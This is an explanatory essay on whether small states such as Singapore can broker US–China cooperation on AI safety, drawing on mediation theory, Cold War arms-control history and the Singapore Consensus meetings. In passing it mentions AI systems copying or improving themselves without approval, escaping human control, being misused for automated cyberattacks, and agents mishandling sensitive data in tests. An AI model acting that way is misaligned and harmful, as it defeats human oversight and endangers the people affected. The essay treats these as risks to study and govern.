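# Can small neutral states like Singapore broker US–China cooperation on AI safety?

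## What can a third country contribute to talks between two rival powers?

The most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI, come mainly from companies in the United States and China. Some of their risks extend beyond both countries. Criminals can use an American or Chinese model to attack a hospital anywhere, and if developers lost control of an AI system, borders would do little to contain it. AI safety is the effort to prevent such serious harm, whether from misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Most countries have no frontier developer, so their governments would have to deal with the consequences of a failure despite having had little say in how companies built the system.

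Britain, Switzerland, France and Singapore have held meetings since 2023 to get Americans and Chinese to talk about AI safety. Washington and Beijing now also talk directly, and in September 2026 they agreed on an AI incident channel for telling each other about dangerous AI events. What a third country can add depends a good deal on the role it takes on.

### Hosts, conveners and brokers

A *host* supplies the venue and the protocol for talks but takes no part in their content. A *convener* chooses the participants and the agenda and steers the meeting towards a text. A *broker* changes what the two rivals agree to, by carrying messages, drafting terms or vouching for facts. One country can play all three roles at different times, but hosting a meeting is not evidence that it acted as a broker.

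Who takes part also matters. Official talks between governments are called *Track I*. In *Track II* talks, scientists, former officials or other experts meet unofficially, so they can try out ideas without committing any government to them.

The four countries are not equally neutral. Switzerland is neutral in law and belongs to no military alliance. Singapore is non-aligned and has no alliance treaty with either power, but it has close security ties with the United States, whose warships and aircraft use its bases. Britain and France are US allies.

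Talks between rivals can leave behind five kinds of result, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. **A joint statement.** Both sides put their names to the same words. This costs little and binds nobody.
2. **A shared research agenda.** Experts from both sides agree on which problems need solving. The Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities from a 2025 conference, is an example.
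3. **A recurring channel.** The same offices or people meet or call again without needing a fresh political decision each time.
4. **An agreed procedure.** Both sides commit in advance to do a particular thing when a particular event occurs, such as notifying the other about an incident.
5. **Verified limits.** Each side accepts a ceiling or a ban, and the other can check that it complies.

The order reflects how much each side gives up, not a sequence that cooperation has to follow. Many joint statements lead to no further cooperation, and two governments could agree on limits without ever having shared a research agenda.

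Another test is whether the two powers would have reached the same result, at about the same time, without the third country. The evidence for this is usually indirect, such as who proposed the site, who wrote the text and where the two sides made concessions.

### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

A neutral go-between may not be believed, though most people assume that go-betweens should be neutral. Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, shared that assumption when he tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982. He sent an envoy to warn the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that the British would fight, as they later did, but Galtieri did not believe the warning.

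The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes the failure to Haig's incentives. Haig sympathised with Britain and wanted Argentina to withdraw, so he had reason to give that warning whether or not it was true. Kydd extends the argument to a mediator with no stake in the dispute, which has the same reason to exaggerate if it wants only to prevent a war.

In a simple example, one side holds 60 percent of something valuable and its rival holds 40 percent. If they fight, the first side has a 40 percent chance of winning everything, and fighting costs it the equivalent of 30 percent of the prize. Only the rival knows its own cost of fighting, which could be anything from zero to 40 percent of the prize, so there is a 50 percent chance that it would rather fight than accept the present split. A mediator then gets a hint about the rival's cost, and such hints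 are right 60 percent of the time.

Suppose the hint is that the rival will probably back down. If the mediator says so, and the holder believes it, the holder's best move is to raise the rival's share from 40 to 50 percent. That leaves a 20 percent risk that the rival refuses and fights. If the mediator lies and says the rival will probably fight, the holder offers about 58 percent, and the risk falls to about 3 percent. (The starting values are Kydd's, and the results follow from the formulas in the paper's appendix.)

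A mediator who cares only about avoiding a fight will therefore lie. The holder can work this out, and so learns nothing from the mediator even when the mediator is telling the truth. The holder has more reason to believe a mediator who is biased in its favour, because a mediator who wants the holder to keep as much as possible would not recommend a needless concession. Kydd's example is the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, who in 1999 persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Kydd notes, however, that other scholars doubt whether Russia was still on Serbia's side by then.

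All of this concerns *resolve*, or whether the other side will fight. In AI safety the more pressing worry is probably cheating, since each power may fear that the other will promise restraint and then race ahead. Kydd (2006) studies this kind of mistrust and reaches the opposite conclusion about bias, finding that in a single round of talks, a mediator biased towards one side cannot build trust between the two.

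The reasoning is easiest to follow in an earlier draft, Kydd's *The Honest Broker* (2005). Two players each decide whether to cooperate, and either may be the type that honours a deal as long as the other does or the type that cheats. The mediator knows something about each player's record and can tell the other. A mediator that favours one player will vouch for it regardless, because it would be happy to see that player cheat successfully. A mediator that wants only cooperation will vouch for both, so neither mediator is credible. A mediator is credible if it would rather see no deal than see either side exploit the other. It has those preferences if it cares about the issue, favours a middling outcome and does not find conflict so harmful that it would say anything to avoid it.

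Concern for its reputation can partly make up for a mediator's wrong preferences. A mediator that expects to be asked again, and to lose that work if it vouches for a side that cheats, can be honest despite a moderate bias. Kydd mentions the Scandinavian countries as states that specialise in conflict resolution and could build such a reputation. President Clinton was in the opposite position at Camp David in 2000, because he had an enormous amount to gain from one success and little prospect of mediating again.

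The two models disagree about bias but agree that a country whose only interest is in the two powers getting along can't say anything credible about either of them. A small state like Singapore doesn't entirely fit that description, because it would suffer if either power cheated on a safety promise. That is close to the preference required in the trust model. But a small trading state also has unusually strong reasons to fear a US–China conflict, and in the model too much fear of conflict ruins credibility.

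Information may be the bigger obstacle. Kydd points out in the 2003 paper that a mediator who only repeats what each side has told it adds nothing, because each side will bluff to the mediator just as it would to its rival. A state that wanted to vouch for an American or Chinese safety measure would need its own way to check whether the measure was real. It would also help if the state faced consequences at home for lying. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that democratic mediators face greater consequences for deception because their media are more likely to expose it.

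Kydd says the resolve model covers only one of a mediator's jobs. Mediators also make proposals and manage agendas, and a country can host talks even if neither side believes what it says. The historical record is a better guide to these other jobs than the theory.

### What third countries did in the Cold War

In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and President Eisenhower agreed by letter that technical experts should study whether anyone could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev offered Moscow as the site. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, replied that he preferred Geneva and that the Swiss government had agreed to this. He was open in principle to experts from uncommitted countries joining, but only later and only if the two sides found them useful.

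The conference ran from 1 July to 21 August. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account from the CIA's archives, Herbert Scoville describes it as in effect a meeting between the USSR and the West. A joint team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced delegations from the USSR, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania, and technical argument between the two sides produced the concessions. When the Soviets presented optimistic theoretical ranges for detecting explosions by sound, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 real observations and showed that the ranges were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western draft with minor changes.

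The number of monitoring stations was harder to agree on. The West wanted about 650 to monitor explosions as small as one kiloton, and the Soviets wanted 100. The Western team then suggested aiming for a system that could distinguish explosions from earthquakes well at five kilotons and above. After that, the West proposed 160–170 stations and the Soviets 130, and the Soviets accepted the Western number just before the talks ended. Switzerland hosted the talks, but the two sides reached the compromise themselves.

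This was about as productive as a shared technical finding gets. The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to open test-ban negotiations by 31 October and, on conditions, to suspend American testing for a year. However, seismic data from American tests that autumn showed that the conclusions on underground explosions needed substantial revision. Meeting in Geneva helped somewhat by sparing the Americans from having to go to Moscow, but another acceptable city could have done the same.

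The hotline between Washington and Moscow came five years later. Both governments had proposed better communications in their 1962 disarmament plans, and the Cuban missile crisis that October made the need obvious. On 20 June 1963, their delegates to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a standing negotiating forum in Geneva, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the link.

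The hotline cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a back-up radio circuit through Tangier. Switzerland hosted the signing, and Sweden and Finland carried messages but had no part in their content. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the terms themselves, split the rental costs, and enciphered the traffic with tapes delivered through their own embassies. After the Cuban missile crisis, they would very likely have set up a hotline even without Geneva as a venue.

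The result was a recurring channel with some agreed procedures for languages, equipment and cable failures. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called it a "limited but practical step forward". According to the official American history printed with the memorandum, the United States used the line during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and it was used again in the 1973 war.

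The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, went furthest and show most clearly how little the venue can matter. Formal negotiations opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and then alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. The American negotiator Gerard Smith had ranked Helsinki last of the possible sites, behind Geneva, Vienna and a plan to use Washington and Moscow. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the choice, he complained that Helsinki was unfit for winter negotiation and full of Soviet agents. But the secretary of state had already mentioned the city to the Soviets, and they accepted it.

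The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that autumn records President Nixon asking "why Helsinki" and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, suggesting that the talks start there and move to Vienna. Finland's part was to be a willing host, and its foreign minister had told the Americans he would be pleased to have the talks if both powers wanted that, according to the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Finland* (1969).

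The United States and the Soviet Union reached the central bargain of their arms talks outside the official negotiations in Helsinki and Vienna. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, trace it to a private channel between the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. In January 1971, at the Soviet embassy, Kissinger offered to accept a deal on anti-missile defences if the Soviets would also freeze new launchers for intercontinental missiles. By late April Moscow had accepted the basic framework. Nixon and Kissinger kept the channel secret from Gerard Smith, who went on leading the official US delegation in Vienna. The 1972 agreements set limits that each power could check with its own satellites, so neither needed a neutral inspector.

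In April 1962, when the test-ban talks were stuck, neutral countries tried to supply the content of an agreement. Eight non-aligned members of the disarmament committee (Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden) put forward a joint memorandum. It mainly proposed relying on national observation posts instead of an international network on Soviet soil. It also suggested a commission of "highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries", to collect and interpret the data, according to a United Nations record of the debate.

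A later United Nations record shows that the Soviet delegate accepted national posts as a basis for a solution. The Soviets then read the memorandum as allowing inspections only by invitation, and the Americans disputed this reading. The eight nations still had real influence over the terms of the debate. In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, the American delegates advised that any new US move should be "at least superficially" related to the eight nations' proposals.

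The eight had drafted terms, as a broker does, but those terms did not make it into the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Richards and Zavales recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the treaty on their own. The rivals reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, the problem that the eight's terms were meant to solve.

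Sweden had more lasting success with a narrower aim. Its delegate to the successor committee formally proposed a group of experts on monitoring a comprehensive test ban (United Nations, 1976), and Sweden later offered to set up an international centre for seismic data. The Group of Scientific Experts ran for twenty years, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. Its designs contributed to the monitoring system of the comprehensive treaty that governments concluded in 1996. Sweden acted as a neutral convener and contributed its own expertise, although the nuclear powers still decided whether to have a treaty. Although it took two decades, this case is the closest of these to what a small state with good scientists might attempt on AI.

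### Is AI too unlike missiles?

One objection to all these comparisons is that governments owned the warheads, whereas private companies develop frontier AI. Trained models are also harder to count than missile silos, which satellites could see, because anyone who holds a model's files can copy them. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that the hotline is the wrong template for most AI risk because nuclear arsenals, unlike AI, sit in known places under a chain of command. Yang notes that Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers access many different models.

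How much this objection matters depends on what negotiators want to agree on. It matters most for verified limits, because it is unclear what an inspector would count. Data centres are large and visible, but seeing one from above does not reveal what it is training. Incident notification has a subtler problem. In 1963 each head of government commanded the weapons that the hotline was about. With AI, the company will often learn of an accident first, and a government cannot pass on what nobody has reported to it. The objection barely applies to a research agenda or a regular meeting, since neither requires counting anything.

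The usual reply is that arms control also began with technical exchange and communication links, well before anyone agreed to limits. Ahead of the 2024 Geneva talks on AI, a senior US official compared them to Cold War diplomacy, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The history partly supports this reply. The SALT agreements came fourteen years after the 1958 conference. Verification also looked very difficult in 1958. Scoville reports that unexplained tremors might prompt as many as 100 inspection requests a year, and that without an inspection a country could always pass off a deep underground test as an earthquake.

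That is a decent argument for starting with modest results, but a much weaker reason to expect limits later. The early contacts led to limits only once both powers wanted them, and a finding about frontier AI may go out of date faster than the 1958 report did. If Yang is right that an early-warning system like those for disease would suit AI better than a hotline, third countries would have more to offer than they did over missiles, because AI incidents would show up on their networks too. Sweden's seismologists would then be a more useful model than its telegraph cable.

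## What have Singapore's meetings of AI scientists achieved?

Singapore has tried something close to the Swedish approach. In April 2025 and May 2026, it brought American, Chinese and other scientists together to agree on which AI safety problems most need research. The meetings were Track II, since nobody was negotiating for a government, but Singaporean officials helped run them and write up the results.

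### Why Singapore wants the builders to talk

Singapore's ministers describe this work as serving the country's own interests and say little about mediation. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said in September 2026 that AI safety had no ready playbook, so Singapore had started from its purpose of improving people's lives (AsiaOne, *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision*, 2026). She told Parliament that month that Singapore joins initiatives whose aims suit its interests and fit with its existing work, according to her ministry (MDDI, 2026). She has also said that incompatible AI standards would be a problem for Singaporean companies.

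Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped plan the 2025 conference, told WIRED magazine that year that Singapore gets on with both East and West. He said Singapore knows that it won't build human-level AI itself and will have to live with what other countries build, so it wants those countries to talk to each other.

Singapore's main asset is its access to both countries. It has a regular Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China, and Teo sits on a United Nations-backed AI commission with members from both. It also has experience hosting politically sensitive meetings, including those between the leaders of China and Taiwan in 2015 and between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2018. Its AI safety institute has technical staff, so Singapore can contribute to the science as well as host meetings.

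### How the 2025 conference reached a text

The first meeting took place on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight academics wrote a consultation draft of the document. Three worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at the Canadian institute Mila and one in Singapore. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science backed by 33 governments, and on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the US standards agency NIST.

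All the participants then received the draft, and the writers revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments. Two of the five writing coordinators were officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), so Singapore was a convener as well as a host.

Endorsing the text didn't commit anyone to much. The document lists its contributors by name, with a notice that their views are "in their individual capacities", and is presented as a synthesis of points of broad consensus. It mentions no vote or signing. An OpenAI researcher on the list, for example, has not committed OpenAI to anything and may well disagree with parts of the text.

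The American contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. About fifteen contributors were affiliated with Chinese institutions, mostly Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but none came from a Chinese company that builds frontier models. Staff from the official safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea took part, as did someone from the EU's AI Office. The list includes no US federal agency or Chinese ministry, and the only American government office on it is New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation.

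### What the scientists thought rivals could share

The 2025 text sorts research into three areas. The first is risk assessment, which means estimating how likely and how severe a harm might be. One method is an "uplift study", in which researchers compare how well people do a task, such as planning a biological attack, with and without help from an AI system.

The second area, development, covers how to build systems that behave as intended. One unsolved problem concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often undo this with a few dozen more training steps on harmful data.

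The third area is control, which means monitoring a system after its release and intervening when it goes wrong. Song and colleagues include mechanisms built into computer chips that could show who is running what, where and on how many chips. They say these could help check compliance with agreements "across borders", though engineers would first have to make them work. This part of the list is the most directly relevant to verified limits between governments.

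Song and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry. They use the term "area of mutual interest" for safety work that competitors gain from sharing. Their examples include risk thresholds, ways of verifying claims about AI systems, and a shared record of serious incidents. A country might also gain from warning others that a new system could help criminals everywhere.

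They exclude methods for bringing out more dangerous capabilities from a system, which could be too sensitive to share. That exclusion may be hard to maintain in practice. Testers can only show that a model is able to break into a power grid if they push it as hard as an attacker would, so a good test may also show others how to carry out the attack. The comparison with Boeing and Airbus also has a weakness, because those companies aren't preparing for a possible war with each other, whereas the American and Chinese governments both see AI as a military asset. The argument is strongest for work such as incident records and common definitions of risk, and gets weaker as the research gets closer to cyberweapons.

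### The second meeting and the joint tests

The scientists met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, this time from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the list and added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. Resilience research includes work on faster ways to patch vulnerable software and better systems for reporting incidents.

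The more important change was in who took part. The 2026 participants included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Others came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Five of the fourteen members of the new steering committee worked at Chinese institutions, compared with two of eight the year before. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the best-known Chinese developers, were still absent.

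Some of the new text takes a firmer position than one might expect from such a group. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and they want developers to test for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before releasing a model. Chinese companies build the leading open-weight models, and Beijing promotes them abroad. Asking for more testing before release therefore affects a Chinese commercial interest, but people from those companies still contributed to the document.

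A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The principles include giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure that people can interrupt it. For each principle, the report describes the relevant rules in several jurisdictions, including the United States and China, and what companies do in practice. Officials may find this easier to use than a list of research problems because it is closer to everyday regulation. According to the report, the evidence is much thinner for some principles than for others, especially where many agents interact.

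Singapore has also tested AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a web page by the country's safety institute, Singapore AISI, summarises an evaluation with South Korea's institute. The testers gave AI agents 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks, and the agents sometimes completed a task but mishandled sensitive data. In a separate exercise, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries used English and regional languages to try to make AI applications leak data.

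These exercises are modest, but they matter if Singapore wants to be a broker. If Kydd is right that a go-between who only repeats what each side has told it adds nothing, Singapore needs to be able to check facts itself. Testing whether an AI office assistant leaks data is a start, but Singapore is still far from being able to tell Beijing that an American company's safeguards work, or Washington that a Chinese company's do. That would require access to models that neither side has much reason to give.

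### Has the list changed anything?

*Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA officials on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that the 2025 Consensus gives governments and developers a shared research roadmap and a common language, and that it can help Southeast Asian countries coordinate. The officials are describing their own conference, and Tegmark was one of its planners. But the claim about a common language is plausible. Both editions define terms such as "control" and "alignment", which researchers use in incompatible ways, and two governments that want to report AI accidents to each other will need to agree on what counts as an accident.

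However, the list is not binding, and laboratories in Beijing and California could agree with every priority on it without ever exchanging results. The US and Chinese governments did not take part in the first meeting, and neither edition comes with money. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues, who stress that their work is "not a policy document", still hoped it would inform research funding and encourage collaboration between competitors.

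The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is weak evidence of the scientists' influence, even though both editions of the Consensus had recommended shared incident reporting. Governments have used hotlines and notification agreements since the 1960s, so officials could easily have thought of one without a conference in Singapore. Better evidence would be a negotiator who took wording from the Consensus, or a joint project that began at the conference.

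It's fairer to count the meetings as the second of the five kinds of result, a shared research agenda, with some signs of becoming a recurring channel. The best evidence that repeating the meetings helps is that Chinese companies joined in 2026. It is hard to say how far Singapore was responsible for this, because by May 2026 the US and Chinese governments were moving towards direct talks, which would have made it safer for the companies to attend.

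### Private meetings have produced bolder proposals

Several of the same scientists were meeting before Singapore invited them. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, all members of the 2026 steering committee, convened a private series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The meetings took place at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. Signatories of the statements they produced include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, and senior Chinese computer scientists.

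Their statements are far more specific than the Consensus. At Ditchley Park they asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing they proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In Venice they called for an international body to help states prepare for AI emergencies through measures such as registering models and setting "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger a response.

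None of this was binding either. The 2026 Consensus reports that attackers used an Anthropic model for largely automated cyberattacks in 2025, which comes uncomfortably close to one of the Beijing red lines. Specific statements do make failure easier to see, though. Anyone can check whether a company spends a third of its research budget on safety, but it's hard to say what would count as breaking the Singapore Consensus.

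Another private channel has dealt with military questions, which the Singapore meetings have not covered. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. Participants, including former officials and retired officers, have discussed topics such as which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how much human oversight such weapons need. A smaller group that meets for years, mostly out of public view, is probably better suited to these topics.

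Singapore brought in a wider range of participants. The scientists would have met without it and had already agreed on harder issues, but a private group of eminent professors can't easily get Huawei, OpenAI and the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes to work on the same text. A government can also supply staff, pay for a second meeting and take the results into official forums. Singapore has at least one such forum where it can use the Consensus, because it chairs the working group on AI governance in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.

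The need for broad agreement seems to have made the Consensus less candid. Both editions exclude AI policy research and keep to technical questions, so neither had to say which country should stop doing what. That partly reflects the purpose of a research agenda. But four people who convened the private dialogues also helped to steer the 2026 text, so a lack of bolder ideas can't explain its caution. The text had more than 100 contributors, some of them employees of competing companies or officials of other governments, and a host that has to stay on good terms with both the US and China, so it could only go as far as the least willing participants would accept.

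### Singapore between two blocs

Staying on good terms with both the United States and China has become harder for Singapore. It is a member of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven signatories of the founding declaration: Singapore, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel. The coalition's stated aim is to "reduce coercive dependencies", and Asia Society notes that the unnamed coercive power is fairly obviously China.

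Singapore has played down its membership. It sent a senior civil servant to the first summit in December 2025. In a statement afterwards, MDDI (2025) focused on investment and called the declaration non-binding. In a reply to Parliament the next month, MDDI (2026) described the decision to take part as ordinary cooperation for mutual benefit.

China has since invited Singapore to join WAICO, the international AI organisation it launched in July 2026. Teo told Parliament in September that the government was considering the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China, and that ASEAN had no common position on WAICO or Pax Silica. The government does not seem to have decided yet. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), five ASEAN members (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar) joined WAICO at its founding, while Singapore and the Philippines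 are the only ASEAN members in Pax Silica.

Singapore may not be able to belong to both the US and Chinese AI blocs. In August 2026 Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, described a draft State Department letter telling 35 partner countries that membership of Pax Silica, the US bloc, "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both blocs. The letter was undated and may never have been sent, and TNW's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose between it* notes that the State Department had not confirmed that it existed. Still, Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, said that the two powers had applied pressure before but were now "much more prepared to do so publicly", according to NTU's *China and US push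 Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026).

Analysts in Singapore see arguments for joining WAICO. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said that membership would give the country more say over AI standards, provided WAICO turned out to be substantial and independent, according to 商傳媒. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy saw membership as a way to get technology that Singapore can't develop at home and to depend less on the United States. The same report included warnings that Washington might retaliate with technology sanctions, a serious threat to a small country that relies on imported chips.

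American chip controls make Singapore's position harder still, because its openness to business becomes a security concern. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean think tank, warned that "neutrality is not insulation", since local firms could unwittingly help Chinese companies get restricted chips and cloud services. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre in Southeast Asia with Chinese customers may now need an American licence, and if Singapore's regulators help enforce the rule, Beijing will see them as rather like American regulators.

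Even so, the scientific meetings have held up better than this might suggest. Singapore joined an American coalition in December 2025 by signing the Pax Silica declaration, yet five months later more Chinese institutions came to its conference than before, including Huawei, which has been under US sanctions for years. That conference took place before China launched WAICO, however, and turning down a direct invitation from Beijing could cause more offence than signing a non-binding declaration in Washington.

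## What did the meetings in Britain, Switzerland and France achieve?

The meetings in Britain, Switzerland and France produced several joint statements and one round of direct talks between the United States and China, with no second round during Biden's presidency. In principle, these meetings should have been worth more than the one in Singapore, because officials can commit their governments and the scientists who met there could not.

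### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The guests included the US vice-president, Kamala Harris; China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui; and company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI.

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had to defend his decision to invite China. In a speech the week before, he argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers (*UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*). His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, told reporters that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded a leading AI nation (HuffPost UK). The AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said that the talks would cover only safety and that Britain would share advances in the technology only with its allies (City AM's *UK minister*).

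Cleverly confirmed China's invitation a week after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing; the researcher denied it. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urged him to reconsider the invitation and work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). She wrote that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. An editorial in the state-owned China Daily (2023) claimed that Washington had also objected, and that Britain therefore planned to have China there only "in some capacity". The editorial was mocking Britain for giving in to American pressure, so it isn't strong evidence that there was any.

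Britain limited China's part in the summit. Chinese officials attended on both days, but the organisers did not invite them to a public meeting on the safety and security risks of AI, according to the South China Morning Post. This was odd, since those risks were the reason for including China. Wu called on countries at the summit to share AI knowledge and make the technology available on open-source terms, which concerns access to AI more than its dangers.

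The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The UK government (2023) described it as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI and of the need for governments to work together. Truss's objection had little force here, because the declaration contained no rule that China could break. By signing, both governments publicly accepted that frontier AI was dangerous enough to need international work. The declaration is a joint statement, the weakest of the five kinds of result, but a convener got both powers to agree to it when they had no official AI talks of their own.

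Bletchley also led to work that outlasted the declaration. Britain commissioned a report on the state of the science from Yoshua Bengio, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, and this became the International AI Safety Report that the Singapore scientists later drew on. Britain also set up the first national AI safety institute, which other countries copied. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed to this influence and judged that inviting China had been politically difficult but correct. However, China was not a member of the international network that the new institutes formed in November 2024, and much of the practical work after the summit took place among countries friendly to the United States.

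China attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the leaders' declaration, which had only 11 signatories. It signed the main texts in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.

### Geneva, May 2024

Two weeks after Bletchley, President Biden and President Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that experts from their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Britain deserves little credit for this. American and Chinese representatives had been preparing the commitment for months, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

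The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House traced the meeting to Woodside in its statement the next day. The Chinese foreign ministry said both sides would keep working to carry out what the two leaders had agreed in San Francisco, according to a translation by the website Geopolitechs. Both governments mentioned Switzerland only as the location. Switzerland hosted the meeting, as it had hosted the nuclear test experts in 1958, but there is no sign that Swiss officials shaped the agenda.

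Technology officials led the American delegation, while a regional diplomat led the Chinese one. The American leaders were Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The Chinese leader was Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

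MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame this mismatch for the way the talks drifted into politics and trade. They probably overstate the mismatch, since Chhabra and Center were policy officials rather than engineers, and several of the Chinese agencies deal with technology every day. But a diplomat who manages the whole relationship with Washington has good reason to raise other issues, and the Chinese side did. It protested about American "restrictions and pressure" on China's AI industry, meaning mainly the export controls on advanced chips. It also wanted joint research projects, according to China-US Focus, and a leading role for the United Nations in governing AI.

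The Americans had their own complaint, about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". Keaten (2024) noted in *US cites 'misuse' of AI by China and others* that the White House didn't explain what misuse it meant, but he pointed to China's AI-assisted surveillance of its citizens.

The meeting did not produce even a joint statement, the weakest kind of result. Its defenders valued it as a start. Manoj Harjani, in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), noted that both governments had set low expectations, but argued that meeting at all set a precedent when relations were so tense. In its statement, China's government called it the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue, implying that more would follow. In June the US cyber ambassador, Nathaniel Fick, said Washington wanted to continue.

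Any explanation of why there was no second round is partly guesswork, but one likely reason is that the two sides wanted different things from the talks. China wanted looser technology controls, but the United States was not going to offer them in a meeting about safety and was considering extending them to AI software. China may therefore have seen little point in another exchange of views. Time was also short, because Biden had only eight months left in office. Harjani had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the talks, and official AI dialogue did not resume until September 2026.

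A better venue would not have solved either problem. A convener might have helped with the mismatch by agreeing on technical topics with both sides beforehand and asking them to send people who could discuss them. Switzerland had no such role in 2024, and it isn't clear that either side would have given it one.

### The nuclear statement in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, at a summit of Pacific Rim economies in Lima. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that both said people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most specific point on AI that the two governments agreed on during Biden's presidency. It came six months after the Geneva talks, which raises the question of whether those talks led to it.

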